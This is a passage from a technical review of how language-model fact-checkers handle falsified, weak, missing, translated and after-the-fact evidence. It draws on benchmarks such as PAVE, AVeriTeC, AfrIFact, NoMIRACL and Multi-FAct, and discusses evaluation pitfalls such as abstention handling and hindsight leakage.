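The margin is the chance that genuine evidence corrects an error minus the chance that false evidence creates one. For confident verdicts, it is about +0.125 for DeepSeek-v3 and −0.393 for Llama3-8B. The study's overall margins for these two models, +0.235 and −0.661, are the sums of their confident and uncertain margins, so they can range from −2 to 2. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only DeepSeek-v3 and Gemini-2.5-flash (+0.085) had positive margins, while GPT-4o-mini was at −0.521. Size seems to help, at least within the Llama3 family, where the 70B model reached +0.50.

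High accuracy without documents offered little protection against false evidence. Before seeing any evidence, Qwen3-32B was right about 87.72% of the claims and DeepSeek-v3 about 64.17%. After seeing false evidence, Qwen had kept a correct verdict on 44.70% of all claims and DeepSeek on 45.06%. Qwen's rates varied a lot between runs, so its position in the ranking is uncertain.

GPT-4o wrote the falsified text as continuous prose, while some of the genuine evidence consists of broken snippets from web pages, so the falsified text may sometimes have been easier to follow. A low margin could therefore partly reflect clearer writing. Three people checked 100 of the falsified passages and found that 88% gave the intended misleading signal. In one published example, a passage about American strikes on Yemen in March 2025 was changed to describe strikes on Oman in March 2026. The changed passage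 doesn't contradict the original claim about Yemen, so a careful verifier would answer "insufficient". But the main test accepted only "supported" and "refuted", and the researchers filtered out abstentions.

#### Events after the training cutoff

Sun and colleagues also collected 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 from Wikipedia's current events pages. All the events happened after the models' training data ended, and without evidence the models had judged every claim wrongly. With genuine evidence, Llama3-8B accepted 97% of the claims, Qwen3-32B 89%, DeepSeek-v3 57% and Gemini-2.5-flash 26%.

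Llama3-8B went from last place to first, but every claim in this set is true, so a verifier that answered "supported" to everything would score 100%. The result does show that Gemini-2.5-flash often rejected new information despite good evidence. Testing whether Llama3-8B relied on the evidence or simply accepted every claim would require false claims about the same events.

The researchers left out new claims that the models had judged correctly without evidence, since those verdicts may have been lucky guesses. For example, GPT-4o-mini's self-reported knowledge cutoff was October 2023, yet it accepted a claim that Everton would play their last match at Goodison Park on 18 May 2025. Its training data covered the club's plans to move and roughly when the season would end, but couldn't have included the date.

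#### Choosing between the document and the prior verdict

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose ignoring evidence that makes a verifier's answers less stable. The system samples the probability that a claim is true several times, with and without the evidence. For each set of answers it calculates

variation = *H*(average *p*) − average *H*(*p*),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when *p* is 0.5. The variation is zero if every sample gives the same probability. If the evidence raises it by more than a small threshold, about 0.06 to 0.08, the system uses the prior verdict.

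In one case, about high school students arrested on campus, ten samples without evidence were all between 0.98 and 1. With conflicting evidence they ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, and because of this wider spread the system ignored the evidence. With equal weight given to tests with correct and incorrect evidence, the method's accuracy was between 57% and 63% on six models. That matched or beat most of the alternatives tested, but it isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing between two verdicts. Stability is also an unreliable sign of truth, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

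### When the search returns weak evidence

Most real searches return text that is related to the claim and may or may not help, rather than a perfect page or a deliberately falsified one. Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than those above, the same prompt with either the claim alone, the claim and passages from a simple word-matching search, or the claim and the annotators' evidence.

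| Input | AVeriTeC, 63 claims | ClimateCheck, 55 claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim alone | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| With retrieved passages | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| With annotators' evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, the model judged four claims in five correctly with no evidence. Reading passages retrieved by search reduced its correct verdicts from 51 to 24, leaving it wrong about most of the claims.

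Claude may have lost marks for answering "insufficient" when the passages didn't settle the claims, which would be a correct judgment of the evidence. Or the passages may have misled it into answering "supported" or "refuted" against the dataset's label. Usmanova and colleagues report only accuracy and macro-F1, an average of the scores for each label, so their results don't show which wrong verdicts Claude gave.

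Some indirect signs suggest that abstentions played a large part. Nearly 60% of the claims in AVeriTeC's training data are labelled "refuted", so a verifier that always gave that verdict would probably have beaten 38.1%. Llama 8B, with passages from a similar search, reached 52.6% on the researchers' larger AVeriTeC test. A strict verifier could well score below a weak one that guesses the common label. ClimateCheck, which compares social media posts with scientific abstracts, contains many more claims labelled "insufficient". Extra abstentions would lower the score less there, and the loss was indeed only nine points. None of this is conclusive, but counting the verdicts in the saved replies would be a simple check.

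The sample is only 63 claims, but chance is unlikely to explain the loss of 27 correct verdicts. Approximate 95% intervals for accuracy are 70% to 89% with the claim alone and 27% to 50% with the retrieved passages. The annotators' evidence added only four correct verdicts on AVeriTeC and one on ClimateCheck, too few to show that good evidence helped this model.

Memorisation may also have raised the claim-only score, because a model released in 2026 may have read many of the fact-checks behind AVeriTeC in training. In that case it would be recalling fact-checkers' conclusions, which it couldn't do for a claim nobody has checked. The 81.0% is therefore a poor guide to how Claude would judge claims about the charity without documents.

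#### Other models and further searches

Weak evidence sometimes helps. On AVeriTeC, retrieved passages raised the accuracy of Llama 8B by 21.6 points and that of Llama 70B by 6.8. On ClimateCheck, they lowered the two models' accuracy by 24.4 and 19.4 points, respectively. ClimateCheck's posts and abstracts share few words, so a word-matching search often returns abstracts on another topic. The effect also depends on the model's accuracy without evidence, which was only 31% for Llama 8B on AVeriTeC. Its accuracy could therefore fall much less than Claude's.

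A similar pattern appears in biomedicine. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), language models that returned only a label scored 0.331 with the claim alone, 0.343 with passages from PubMed (a database of medical research), and 0.648 with the annotators' evidence. Adding the PubMed passages lowered the score of a set of trained classifiers from 0.547 to 0.386. The models could evidently use good evidence, but the search rarely provided it.

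When Claude could ask for a second search, accuracy rose from 38.1% to 47.6% on AVeriTeC but fell from 60.0% to 56.4% on ClimateCheck. Claude requested the extra search for only 16 of the 63 AVeriTeC claims. It gave a verdict on the other 47 after the first search, though some of those verdicts may have been "insufficient".

A system can also use rules to make its verdicts depend on evidence, as in the checking system that Pavlíček and colleagues traced. The rules did more harm with the full collections than with the small corpora, overturning 20 correct verdicts and fixing only six wrong ones. When the passages are weak, a verifier may more often reach the right verdict without being able to cite evidence for it. Overturning such a verdict lowers accuracy even when the rule works as intended. But the rules also made mistakes, so not all 20 cases are of this kind.

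### When missing evidence counts as a risk

A verifier's response to poor evidence also depends on what its designers tell it to do when evidence is missing. One example is ARGUS, a system that reviews economics papers that estimate a policy's effect by comparing changes in places with and without it (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*). Such estimates rely on assumptions, for example that both groups followed the same trend before the policy. For each of eleven assumptions and design requirements, ARGUS looks for evidence in the paper and rates the risk as low, medium or high.

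A keyword search selects up to four parts of the paper. GPT-4o then labels each one as relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant. If all are irrelevant, a fixed rule records "unknown" and the process stops. Otherwise GPT-4o reads the selected text and rates the risk, with instructions to treat missing evidence as high risk.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on five general economics papers, which gave 55 ratings.

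| Result of the search | Unknown | High | Medium | Low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing relevant | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only partly relevant text | 0 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Relevant text | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

GPT-4o answered "unknown" in all 22 cases when the search returned nothing, but "high" in 20 of 22 when it returned off-target passages. For 19 of those 20 high ratings, it gave missing evidence as the reason. A slightly better search could therefore make a paper look much worse, because one partly relevant passage was enough to change the rating from "unknown" to "high".

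Both outcomes follow largely from the design. The fixed rule guarantees the 22 abstentions, so they don't show that GPT-4o would have abstained without the rule. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues gave the model whole papers and allowed it to answer "unknown", but told it to do so sparingly. It answered "unknown" once in 275 ratings. ARGUS abstained on 38.9% of the same ratings.

The choice of model also affects the results. In another test, the researchers took a short invented study and deleted the section relevant to each of the eleven requirements, one at a time. With GPT-4o, the system abstained six times and gave three high ratings. With Llama 3.1 8B, it abstained once and gave ten high ratings. The results differed under the same rule because the models differed in what they counted as partly relevant.

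Missing evidence can be a reasonable concern when authors would normally report it, as with a test of earlier trends. But ARGUS had often seen only a few sections on other topics, so evidence it treated as missing could have been elsewhere in the paper. Saeed and Razniewski's rule for LLMpedia avoids this error by never counting a claim as refuted just because the sources don't mention it.

Two annotators who had not worked on ARGUS rated the same papers and then resolved their disagreements. Only two of their 55 ratings were high. Of the 33 ratings that ARGUS completed, 25 were more severe than theirs and none was less severe. Both annotators found evidence in 19 of the 22 cases that ARGUS had marked "unknown", so most of those abstentions were failed searches.

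When Zhang and colleagues changed every high rating based on partly relevant text to medium, exact agreement with the annotators rose from 8 to 25 of the 33 ratings. But the annotators had rated 26 of them medium, so a system that always answered "medium" would have agreed slightly more often. The change also leaves the system using the wrong passages. Searching the rest of the paper before rating would address the cause and would probably also recover some of the 19 cases.

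## Low-resource languages

Suppose a grounding check labels only 20% of the claims in a Wolof text as supported. The text may be full of errors, but the check can also fail to recognise true claims as supported. The corpus may hold few documents in Wolof, the search may miss the right one, or the verifier may misread the language. If the system first translates the text into English, the translation may also change a claim's meaning.

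These losses multiply. If the corpus covers half of the true claims, the search finds evidence for 60% of those, the verifier recognises that evidence 80% of the time and the translation preserves 95% of the claims, then about 23% of the true claims are marked as supported (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95). Coverage of 90% and a search that finds evidence for a third of the covered claims would give the same result. In either case, a perfect verifier would raise it only to about 29%, so it helps to find out which stage is failing before trying to fix one, which requires experiments that change one thing at a time.

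| Failure | Keep the same | Change | Sign of the failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few documents | Claims with known labels, and the verifier | Swap the small corpus for a larger one | More true claims come out as supported |
| A search that misses them | The content of the claims and documents | The language of both | The right document drops in the ranking |
| A verifier that misreads | The claim and the right passage | The language of both | Accuracy falls |
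| A translation that alters the claim | The evidence and the verifier | Use the original claim, then its translation | The verdict changes |

### Biographies in nine languages, then nineteen

In *Multi-FAct* (2024), Shafayat, Kim and colleagues extended FActScore to biographies in nine languages, including Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. Their system translates each biography into English, splits it into claims and checks them against English Wikipedia. They chose English as the reference because Wikipedia editions differ so much in size and scope that scores against different editions wouldn't be comparable. Parts of FActScore's software also work only in English.

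They then ran a test similar to the first experiment in the table. They took biographies of 157 people, in which human annotators had already labelled the claims, and replaced the English Wikipedia articles used as sources with translated articles from eight other language editions. With the English articles, the scores nearly matched the human ones. The errors were larger with French, Spanish and German articles, and larger still with Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic ones.

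The error generally shrank as articles got longer, which suggests that the main problem was missing detail. An edition's article count can therefore be misleading. Northern Sámi Wikipedia has about 7,900 articles, but they average about 500 characters, and many are automated entries on towns around the world.

Merging articles from the Asian-language editions reduced the error to about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and merging all the non-English articles brought it close to zero. But Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that merging can't help with someone who has one short article in one language. Many local politicians have no English article.

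Swahili was among the highest-scoring languages, alongside English, Spanish, French and German, when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote biographies of heads of state and their claims were checked against English Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that are correct, and the English biographies contained many more correct claims, so a high score in Swahili doesn't mean the models were as useful in Swahili as in English. Heads of state are also a subject that English Wikipedia covers well.

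An October 2024 study tested the choice of reference more widely. In *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) had six open models write biographies of 485 people in 19 languages. They used three set-ups:

- They prompted the model in the target language and checked the answer against that language's Wikipedia.
- They translated the same answer into English and checked it against English Wikipedia.
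- They prompted the model in English for an answer in the target language, then translated and checked it in the same way.

The last two set-ups differ only in the language of the prompt. The first two use the same answers but differ in both the reference and the amount of translation, so either could explain a difference in their scores. Scores varied by language in all three set-ups, particularly between high-resource and low-resource languages. In Javanese and Malay, the models rarely wrote in the requested language, so most answers had failed before any fact-check.

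As a control, Chataigner and colleagues checked English Wikipedia against itself. It usually scored between 90% and 100%, so the method can lose up to ten points even when the source covers every claim. Wikipedias in other languages scored much lower when checked against the English one. Some of those articles may contain errors, but many of the differences must be true details that the English article leaves out, and FActScore's two labels don't distinguish these from errors. A model that reproduced the Swahili article perfectly would therefore also get a low score.

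Coverage in this study was also unusually good because everyone in it had an article in all 19 languages. Most were American or spoke English. The gaps would probably be wider for people with very little coverage on English Wikipedia.

### Noticing that no passage has the answer

Small corpora make it more important that a model can tell when the retrieved text doesn't settle a question. *Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2023) tested this in 18 languages with a dataset called NoMIRACL. Native speakers wrote questions after reading a snippet of Wikipedia in their own language. A search returned up to ten passages for each question, and the speakers judged whether any was relevant. A model then read the question and passages and had to reply either that the answer was present or "I don't know".

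The hallucination rate is how often a model marks an answer as present when no passage contains one. The error rate is how often it outputs "I don't know" when a passage does contain the answer. Averaged over the languages, GPT-4 had a hallucination rate of 35.5%, and Llama 2's was above 80%. Llama 3 8B had a lower hallucination rate, 26.8%, but an error rate of 45.3%.

Hallucination rates were lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, both low-resource languages. Thakur and colleagues suggest that searches of a small Wikipedia return obviously off-topic passages, which makes "I don't know" an easy answer. That may be part of the reason, but their detailed results for Mistral-7B point to another cause. The table shows how often this model answered "I don't know".

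| Language | No passage has the answer | A passage has the answer | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 57.2% | 8.0% | 49 points |
| Swahili | 85.2% | 57.6% | 28 points |
| Yoruba | 76.4% | 50.0% | 26 points |
| Telugu | 26.0% | 17.6% | 8 points |

In Swahili and Yoruba, Mistral-7B answered "I don't know" to at least half of the questions whose answers were in the text it was given, the two highest error rates among the 18 languages. It abstained often in these languages whether or not an answer was present, and it distinguished the two cases much less accurately than in English. In Telugu, it usually reported that an answer was present even when there was none. Ranking the languages by hallucination rate alone would put Swahili first and Telugu last, though the model performed poorly in both.

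Changing the prompt usually reduced one type of error but increased the other. Repeating the instructions at the end lowered Mistral-7B's error rate by 15.2 points but raised its hallucination rate by 15.9 points. Asking for an explanation lowered the hallucination rate by 9.7 points but raised the error rate by 8.3 points.

NoMIRACL also gives a rough indication of how often small Wikipedias lack an answer. It contains 3,814 Yoruba questions with no relevant passage and 782 with at least one, compared with 656 and 2,589 for English. These aren't true rates, because the researchers sampled the two groups differently, and even Korean has more than twice as many questions without a relevant passage as with one. The annotators also judged only the retrieved passages, so a question counted as having no relevant passage may have an answer elsewhere in Wikipedia.

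### AfrIFact

The experiments in the table above need the same claims and documents in several languages. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) partly meets this need with a benchmark of 18,256 claims in English and ten African languages. About half of the claims concern health. The researchers couldn't find enough structured health documents in the African languages, so they started from 93 English articles on the World Health Organization's website. Annotators wrote 848 English claims about these articles, and human translators put the articles and claims into all ten African languages.

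The other half of the claims cover culture and news. Annotators wrote them separately for each language, using local Wikipedia articles and news reports, so their content differs between languages.

In the health half, every language has the same documents, so coverage can't explain differences between languages. The next table gives the results, with the African languages ordered by how much text one large web collection holds in each. The search scores are for AfriE5, a search model adapted to African languages. They range from 0 to 1 and are highest when the relevant documents are at the top of the first ten results. The last two columns give GPT-5.2's results for judging claims when it was given the right document.

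| Language | Web text (MB) | Search, own language | Search, all languages | Verdicts, document only | Verdicts, evidence marked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | – | 0.593 | 0.299 | 88.3% | 83.2% |
| Swahili | 2,400 | 0.525 | 0.287 | 84.8% | 82.5% |
| Hausa | 630 | 0.394 | 0.222 | 83.0% | 78.2% |
| Amharic | 509 | 0.431 | 0.237 | 87.0% | 81.0% |
| Shona | 266 | 0.412 | 0.227 | 85.1% | 80.8% |
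| Zulu | 257 | 0.424 | 0.258 | 80.7% | 77.4% |
| Igbo | 251 | 0.431 | 0.250 | 83.7% | 79.5% |
| Yoruba | 239 | 0.301 | 0.172 | 82.1% | 78.5% |
| Oromo | 88 | 0.449 | 0.215 | 82.5% | 78.7% |
| Twi | 25 | 0.391 | 0.186 | 79.2% | 75.6% |
| Wolof | 5 | 0.408 | 0.174 | 77.4% | 73.9% |
| African average | | 0.417 | 0.223 | 82.5% | 78.6% |

#### Finding the documents

AfriE5 scored 0.593 when searching within English and averaged 0.417 when searching within each African language. The amount of web text in a language doesn't explain the ranking very well, since Oromo scored higher than Hausa with about a seventh as much text.

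Scores in the second search column are much lower, and the task is harder. The corpus contains all 11 versions of each document, and a system gets a full score only if all of its top ten results are versions of the right document. A system that ranked the version in the query's language first and found no others would score 0.22. AfriE5 evidently found some of the translations. Another model, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, did slightly better within the African languages, at 0.424, but scored only 0.114 across languages, about what it could score by finding only the versions in the query's language.

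Azime and colleagues report that culture and news documents are easier to retrieve than health documents. Their main results for multilingual-e5-large-instruct give African-language averages of 0.532 for culture and news and 0.113 for health, but only the health score requires documents in every language. When only own-language documents count for both subjects, the health score is 0.421, and the gap is about a quarter of what the main results show.

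The benchmark also tests whether a system can pick out the evidence sentences once it has the right document. On health claims, simple word matching scored 0.781 in English and 0.381 in the African languages. Some of this drop may come from how the benchmark was made. Annotators wrote each English claim while looking at the document, so the two often share words, and that overlap can disappear when people translate the claim and the document separately. In the African languages, word matching did much better on the native claims about culture and news, averaging 0.542. In Shona it reached 0.796, above the 0.751 for English.

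#### Judging the claims

When given the right document, GPT-5.2 was 5.7 points less accurate on health claims in the African languages than in English. For a strong model, finding the document therefore seems to be a bigger problem than reading the language. Errors in the translated claims and documents may account for part of the remaining gap. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may have narrowed it further.

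Open models did worse. Gemma-3-27B averaged 60.7% on the same African-language claims and ranged from 44.2% in Twi to 74.4% in Swahili.

The last two columns of the table compare GPT-5.2's accuracy when it received only the whole document with its accuracy when it also received the evidence sentences separately. Adding these sentences lowered its average accuracy on African health claims from 82.5% to 78.6%, but raised it from 79.6% to 81.9% on culture and news. Because such effects were small or inconsistent across many models, Azime and colleagues suggest that models often rely more on their own knowledge than on the evidence. This doesn't follow, because the evidence was in the document both times, and a verifier that read the whole document carefully would gain little from seeing it again. Removing the evidence, as Deng and colleagues did in their tests, would better test whether models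 depend on it.

Marking made the verdicts more cautious. On health, models wrongly answered "supported" less often and chose "insufficient" more often. On culture and news, they became better at recognising claims that the document didn't settle.

GPT-5.2's overall accuracy also limits how badly it could have used the "insufficient" label. A third of the health claims have that label, and with the document alone, GPT-5.2 was wrong about 17.5% of all the African-language claims. Even if every error had fallen on an "insufficient" claim, it would have recognised 47% of them. By similar arithmetic, at least 65% of its "insufficient" verdicts were correct. The true figures may be much higher, but these claims were probably easier than most because annotators wrote them to be unrelated to the document. Claims that are related to the document but not settled by it would be a harder test.

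#### Examples and fine-tuning

The largest gain came from adding three worked examples to the prompt. With marked evidence, the examples raised the average accuracy of AfriqueQwen-14B, a model adapted to African languages, from 33.7% to 77.3% on health. But they seem mainly to have taught the model how to answer, so the gain is little evidence of how well it reads those languages. Without examples, its accuracy in six of the 11 languages, including English, was exactly 33.24%, the score a model would get by giving every claim the same label. In English, the examples raised its accuracy by 59 points.

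Once it could do the task, the differences between languages became clearer. It reached 92.3% in English and over 86% in Shona, Oromo and Swahili, but only 58.2% in Twi and 55.0% in Wolof, the two languages with the least web text. GPT-5.2 was also weakest in those two.

Fine-tuning the same model on AfrIFact's small training set raised its accuracy by up to 26 points, to 60.0%, well below what three examples achieved. The fine-tuned model scored 12.8 points higher on health claims when the evidence was marked, and the researchers conclude that it had learned to use evidence. Among health claims, though, they describe marking evidence only for those that the document supports or refutes. If the evidence field was empty for the rest, the model could have learned that an empty field means "insufficient", like the verifier that Qiu and colleagues trained on a "no evidence" marker. On culture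 and news, where annotators selected sentences for all three kinds of claim, marking the evidence raised the fine-tuned model's score by only half a point.

### What translation does to a claim

Many systems avoid these problems by translating everything into English, but this adds the fourth failure. Shafayat and colleagues rejected Google Translate early on because it didn't keep the person's gender consistent through a biography. Swahili uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator has to work out which is meant, and a wrong guess turns a true claim into a false one.

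To test GPT-3.5 instead, they had GPT-4 translate human-labeled English biographies into eight languages, then ran the translations through their usual system, which translates text back into English. The average scores were off by at most four points. The correlation with the human scores was between 0.80 and 0.84, compared with 0.84 for the untranslated English.

That is reassuring about averages but less so about single claims, because the average stays the same if translation makes one true claim look false and one false claim look true. The texts also began in English, and a machine translation of an English sentence is probably easier to translate back than a sentence written by a Swahili journalist. A stricter test would start with claims that native speakers wrote and compare the verdicts on human and machine translations of each.

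Translation quality depends heavily on how much translated text a language has. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, reports that quality clearly improves above about a million parallel documents (texts paired with their translations). Translations are still bad for some languages above that number, perhaps because their texts are poor or cover few subjects.

Translation quality can itself be hard to measure. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) includes a review of 50 of the reference translations used to grade the models. These references averaged 2.94 out of 5. Some were in the wrong language, and 32% of the content was religious. The problems were worst in Fongbe, a language of Benin. A good translation can get a low grade for differing from a bad reference, and a model that does well on religious texts may still mistranslate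 a claim about a clinic.

### Checking against English sources

Searching English documents would probably work well for AfrIFact's health claims, because the World Health Organization published the facts in English first. If translation were perfect, results for claims in African languages would match those for English: the search score would rise from 0.417 to 0.593, and accuracy with GPT-5.2 would rise from 82.5% to 88.3%. Real translation would lose some of that gain. The same approach should work for chemistry, international football or the terms of a treaty, since somebody has usually recorded these in English.

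Checking claims against English sources works less well for local facts. In *The AI Democratization Paradox*, Zhu and Walker (2026) measured how far the ten largest Wikipedias overlap, using the most-read 5% of articles in each. English had more than 60% to 70% of the Portuguese and Spanish articles, so up to about a third of the most-read articles in two major languages had no English version. The missing share is probably larger for minor topics in small languages. An English article may also leave out the detail being checked, as the tests by Chataigner and colleagues suggest.

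In an invented example, a Shona text says that a village clinic in Zimbabwe opened in 1998. The local council's records confirm this, but they exist only in Shona. A check that searches only English sources and finds no mention of the clinic returns "insufficient", but the missing mention is hardly evidence against the claim.

The outcome can be worse if English sources do mention the clinic. Suppose a foreign donor's report says that it opened in 2003, when the donor paid for a new building. The check then returns "refuted". The verifier has read its evidence correctly, but the system has relied on an outsider's account without weighing it against the local one. This would happen most often with matters that outsiders describe differently, such as land disputes, place names and the number of people killed in a protest. Outsiders are sometimes more reliable, for example where the government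 controls the local press, but a system that searches only in English will favor their accounts in every case.

It makes sense to search in both English and the language of the claim, and to record which one the evidence came from. If Shona records support 1998 and an English report gives 2003, the reader should see both dates. A third language may be more useful than English. Newspapers in Senegal publish mostly in French, so evidence about a Wolof claim concerning Dakar is more likely to be in French. Two separate questions are whether a model could judge such a claim from its own knowledge, and whether frequent abstention is fair to people who speak these languages.

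### When the local corpus is machine-translated

Searching in the local language helps only if people who know the language wrote or checked the documents. In September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee decided to close Greenlandic Wikipedia. According to the decision, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, although the language has about 60,000 speakers. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine translators, and more recently AI tools, had often produced nonsense, which the only active administrator had to find and delete.

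*MameLoshnLM* (2026) examines the Yiddish part of mC4, a large web collection used to train language models. At least 29.8% of the documents appear to be machine-translated, and another 21.9% are Hebrew texts that software misclassified as Yiddish. Over half of the Yiddish part is therefore unsuitable as evidence in Yiddish. Training a verifier on such text could also make it worse at reading the language.

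A bad document can be worse for a grounding check than a missing one. If an article gives a mistranslated date, the check will mark a claim with the correct date as "refuted" and a claim with the wrong date as "supported". Without the article, it would mark both as "insufficient".

Zhu and Walker found evidence on the other side when they studied Wikipedia's translation tool, which added Google Translate in January 2019. The number of translated articles rose by 139% in the later months of the study, yet editors deleted a smaller share of them than before. A structural quality score, based on features such as references, sections and length, also rose slightly.

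Neither measure tests accuracy, though. A mistranslated article can have plenty of references and neat sections. A low deletion rate is a good sign in an edition with many active editors, but in a tiny one it may only mean that nobody has read the articles. The largest editions gained over ten times as many translations as the smallest, so the overall results mostly describe communities that can check what they publish. Greenlandic Wikipedia is only one case, but most small editions are closer to it.

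Even a good Swahili translation of an English article doesn't corroborate the article's claims, because it depends on the article. After the change, the share of translations that came from English rose from 68% to 81%. A system that searched only Swahili Wikipedia could still be repeating what English-language sources say about East Africa. A checker could trace an article made with Wikipedia's translation tool to the original and count the two as one source. Text pasted in from another translator is harder to trace.

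The problem may soon reach languages that have no Wikipedia yet. The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* describes MinT, a translation service that Wikimedia has run since 2023. MinT covers more than 70 languages that editors' other translation services do not, including 27 that have no Wikipedia edition. If editors use MinT to start one, the first articles a grounding check finds in that language may be translations from English.

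## New events, before reliable reports exist

When an event is only hours old, the evidence needed to check a claim about it may not exist anywhere. This differs from a check on a Shona text, which may fail because the evidence is in a language or an archive that the corpus leaves out. Usually the claim circulates first, news reports follow, and a fact-check comes last, if anyone writes one. The table traces a made-up example of a false rumour about a dam.

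| Time | What is online | Correct verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 08:00 | A post with a photo claims that the dam above a town has cracked | insufficient |
| Monday 09:00 | Hundreds of accounts and two automated news sites repeat the post | insufficient |
| Monday 12:00 | Local radio reports that engineers are inspecting the dam | insufficient |
| Monday 18:00 | The water company publishes the inspection, which found no crack | refuted |
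| Thursday | A fact-checker traces the photo to a different dam | refuted |

At 09:00 on Monday, every page that mentions the crack supports the claim. These pages all copy one post, so they don't corroborate it, but a verifier that only compares the claim with the retrieved text will probably label it "supported". On Thursday the same verifier, unchanged, would probably label it "refuted", because other people have by then investigated the rumour and published the answer.

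### Evidence that arrives with the fact-check

Researchers usually build their benchmarks after reliable reports exist. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, argue that most work on automated checking therefore assumes evidence that doesn't exist when a false claim is new. The benchmark FEVER contains the claim that Telemundo is an English-language television network, which a page about the network can easily refute. A real rumour held that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Nobody publishes a denial of such a claim before someone has made it. Fact-checkers refuted the rumour by finding its false assumption, that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

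To find out how common this is, Glockner and colleagues read PolitiFact and Snopes fact-checks of 100 false or mostly false claims. They set aside 25 that depended on tasks such as recognising a manipulated image or a scam page, and sorted the other 75 by the main method the fact-checkers used.

| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
| --- | --- |
| They showed that the reasoning or source behind it doesn't support it | 35 |
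| They found evidence that contradicts the claim itself | 20 |
| They traced it to a source that isn't credible, such as satire | 14 |
| They found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 |
| They relied on experts alone | 1 |

A grounding check searches for the kind of evidence in the second row, which fact-checkers used to settle 20 of the 75 claims. For 49 others, they needed to know where the claim came from, which a system that reads only the claim's words can't determine. Contradicting evidence may have existed for more than 20 claims, since fact-checkers had less reason to look for it once they had found a rumour's origin.

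The same researchers then examined MultiFC, a dataset that pairs claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with Google search results. They counted evidence as leaked if it came from a fact-checking article or discussed the claim's truth, since such evidence would not have existed before the fact-check. They searched for web addresses and phrases typical of leaked evidence and found it for about 70% of 16,244 false or misleading claims. Manual checks confirmed leaked evidence for 97 of 100 flagged claims and found some for 32 of 100 unflagged ones, so the true share is probably more than three quarters.

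Glockner and colleagues found refuting evidence for only five of the 68 unflagged claims without any leak. Once the fact-checks are removed, very little contradicts these claims. Later evidence can also mislead by supporting a claim that was false when it was made. Five such claims in the sample had since come true, so the newer pages supported them.

A small language model trained on this dataset depended heavily on the leaks. On claims from PolitiFact, its accuracy was 59.3% when the evidence contained a leak and 25.9% when it didn't. The second figure is closer to the accuracy it could have achieved when the claims were new.

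### How much hindsight adds to a score

Later benchmarks such as AVeriTeC try to keep fact-checking articles out of the evidence, but ordinary pages can also be published after a claim. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) measured how much those later pages help. They looked for the publication date of each piece of evidence in AVeriTeC, then gave Qwen3-14B, a small open model, up to five pieces per claim, chosen either from the whole dataset or only from evidence they could date to the day of the claim or earlier.

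| AVeriTeC claims | Number | Accuracy, earlier evidence only | Accuracy, all evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With no datable earlier evidence | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| With some earlier evidence | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% |

Removing the date limit on evidence produced about 160 more correct verdicts, about 120 of them in the top row, where the model otherwise had no evidence. Where the model had evidence both with and without the limit, the gain was only about three points. Lu and Setiawan treat this as the upper limit for hindsight in the strict sense, because their date filter also removed earlier pages that they couldn't date.

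Missing dates probably also make the 54% in the top row much higher than the true share of claims for which nothing useful existed on the day. Only 40% of the evidence had a trustworthy date on the page or in its URL, and only 19% of that dated evidence was newer than the claim.

The benchmark also makes the model look better than it is, because Lu and Setiawan left out claims labelled "not enough evidence" and asked for "supported" or "refuted" every time. A model with nothing to read could therefore score 74.6%. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 68% on a similar set of these claims. A checker working on the day should often have answered "insufficient", which the test did not allow.

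*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) describes QuanTemp++, a dataset whose builders tried to keep hindsight out of the evidence. They excluded more than 150 fact-checking sites and limited search results to pages from before the claim. Lu and Setiawan found that about 4% of its evidence was still newer than the claim, and removing the date limit made no measurable difference to accuracy. A benchmark with little hindsight in its evidence therefore seems possible, at least for claims about numbers.

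A date filter can't remove what the model learned in training. Lu and Setiawan also asked Qwen3-14B about AVeriTeC claims without evidence, first as written and then with names, places and dates replaced by placeholders. Overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims that the model correctly labelled true fell from 42% to 13%. For example, it rated the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020 as certainly true with the names included and certainly false without them.

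Some of that drop is unavoidable, since nobody can verify a claim about an unnamed rapper. As a control, the researchers used GPT-2-XL, whose training data ended in 2017, and its verdicts moved the other way, towards "true". GPT-2-XL is too weak to be a good stand-in for a modern model that wasn't trained on these events, but the contrast suggests that Qwen3-14B was drawing on training data about how some of these stories ended. In PAVE, Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by using events from after the models' training, but the evidence they supplied was written after the events.

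### Asking before and after a fact-check

A more direct test is to question chatbots while a rumour is spreading and again after someone has debunked it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, did this with fake content and false claims circulating online, on subjects including AI-generated images, wars and royal quarrels. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims.

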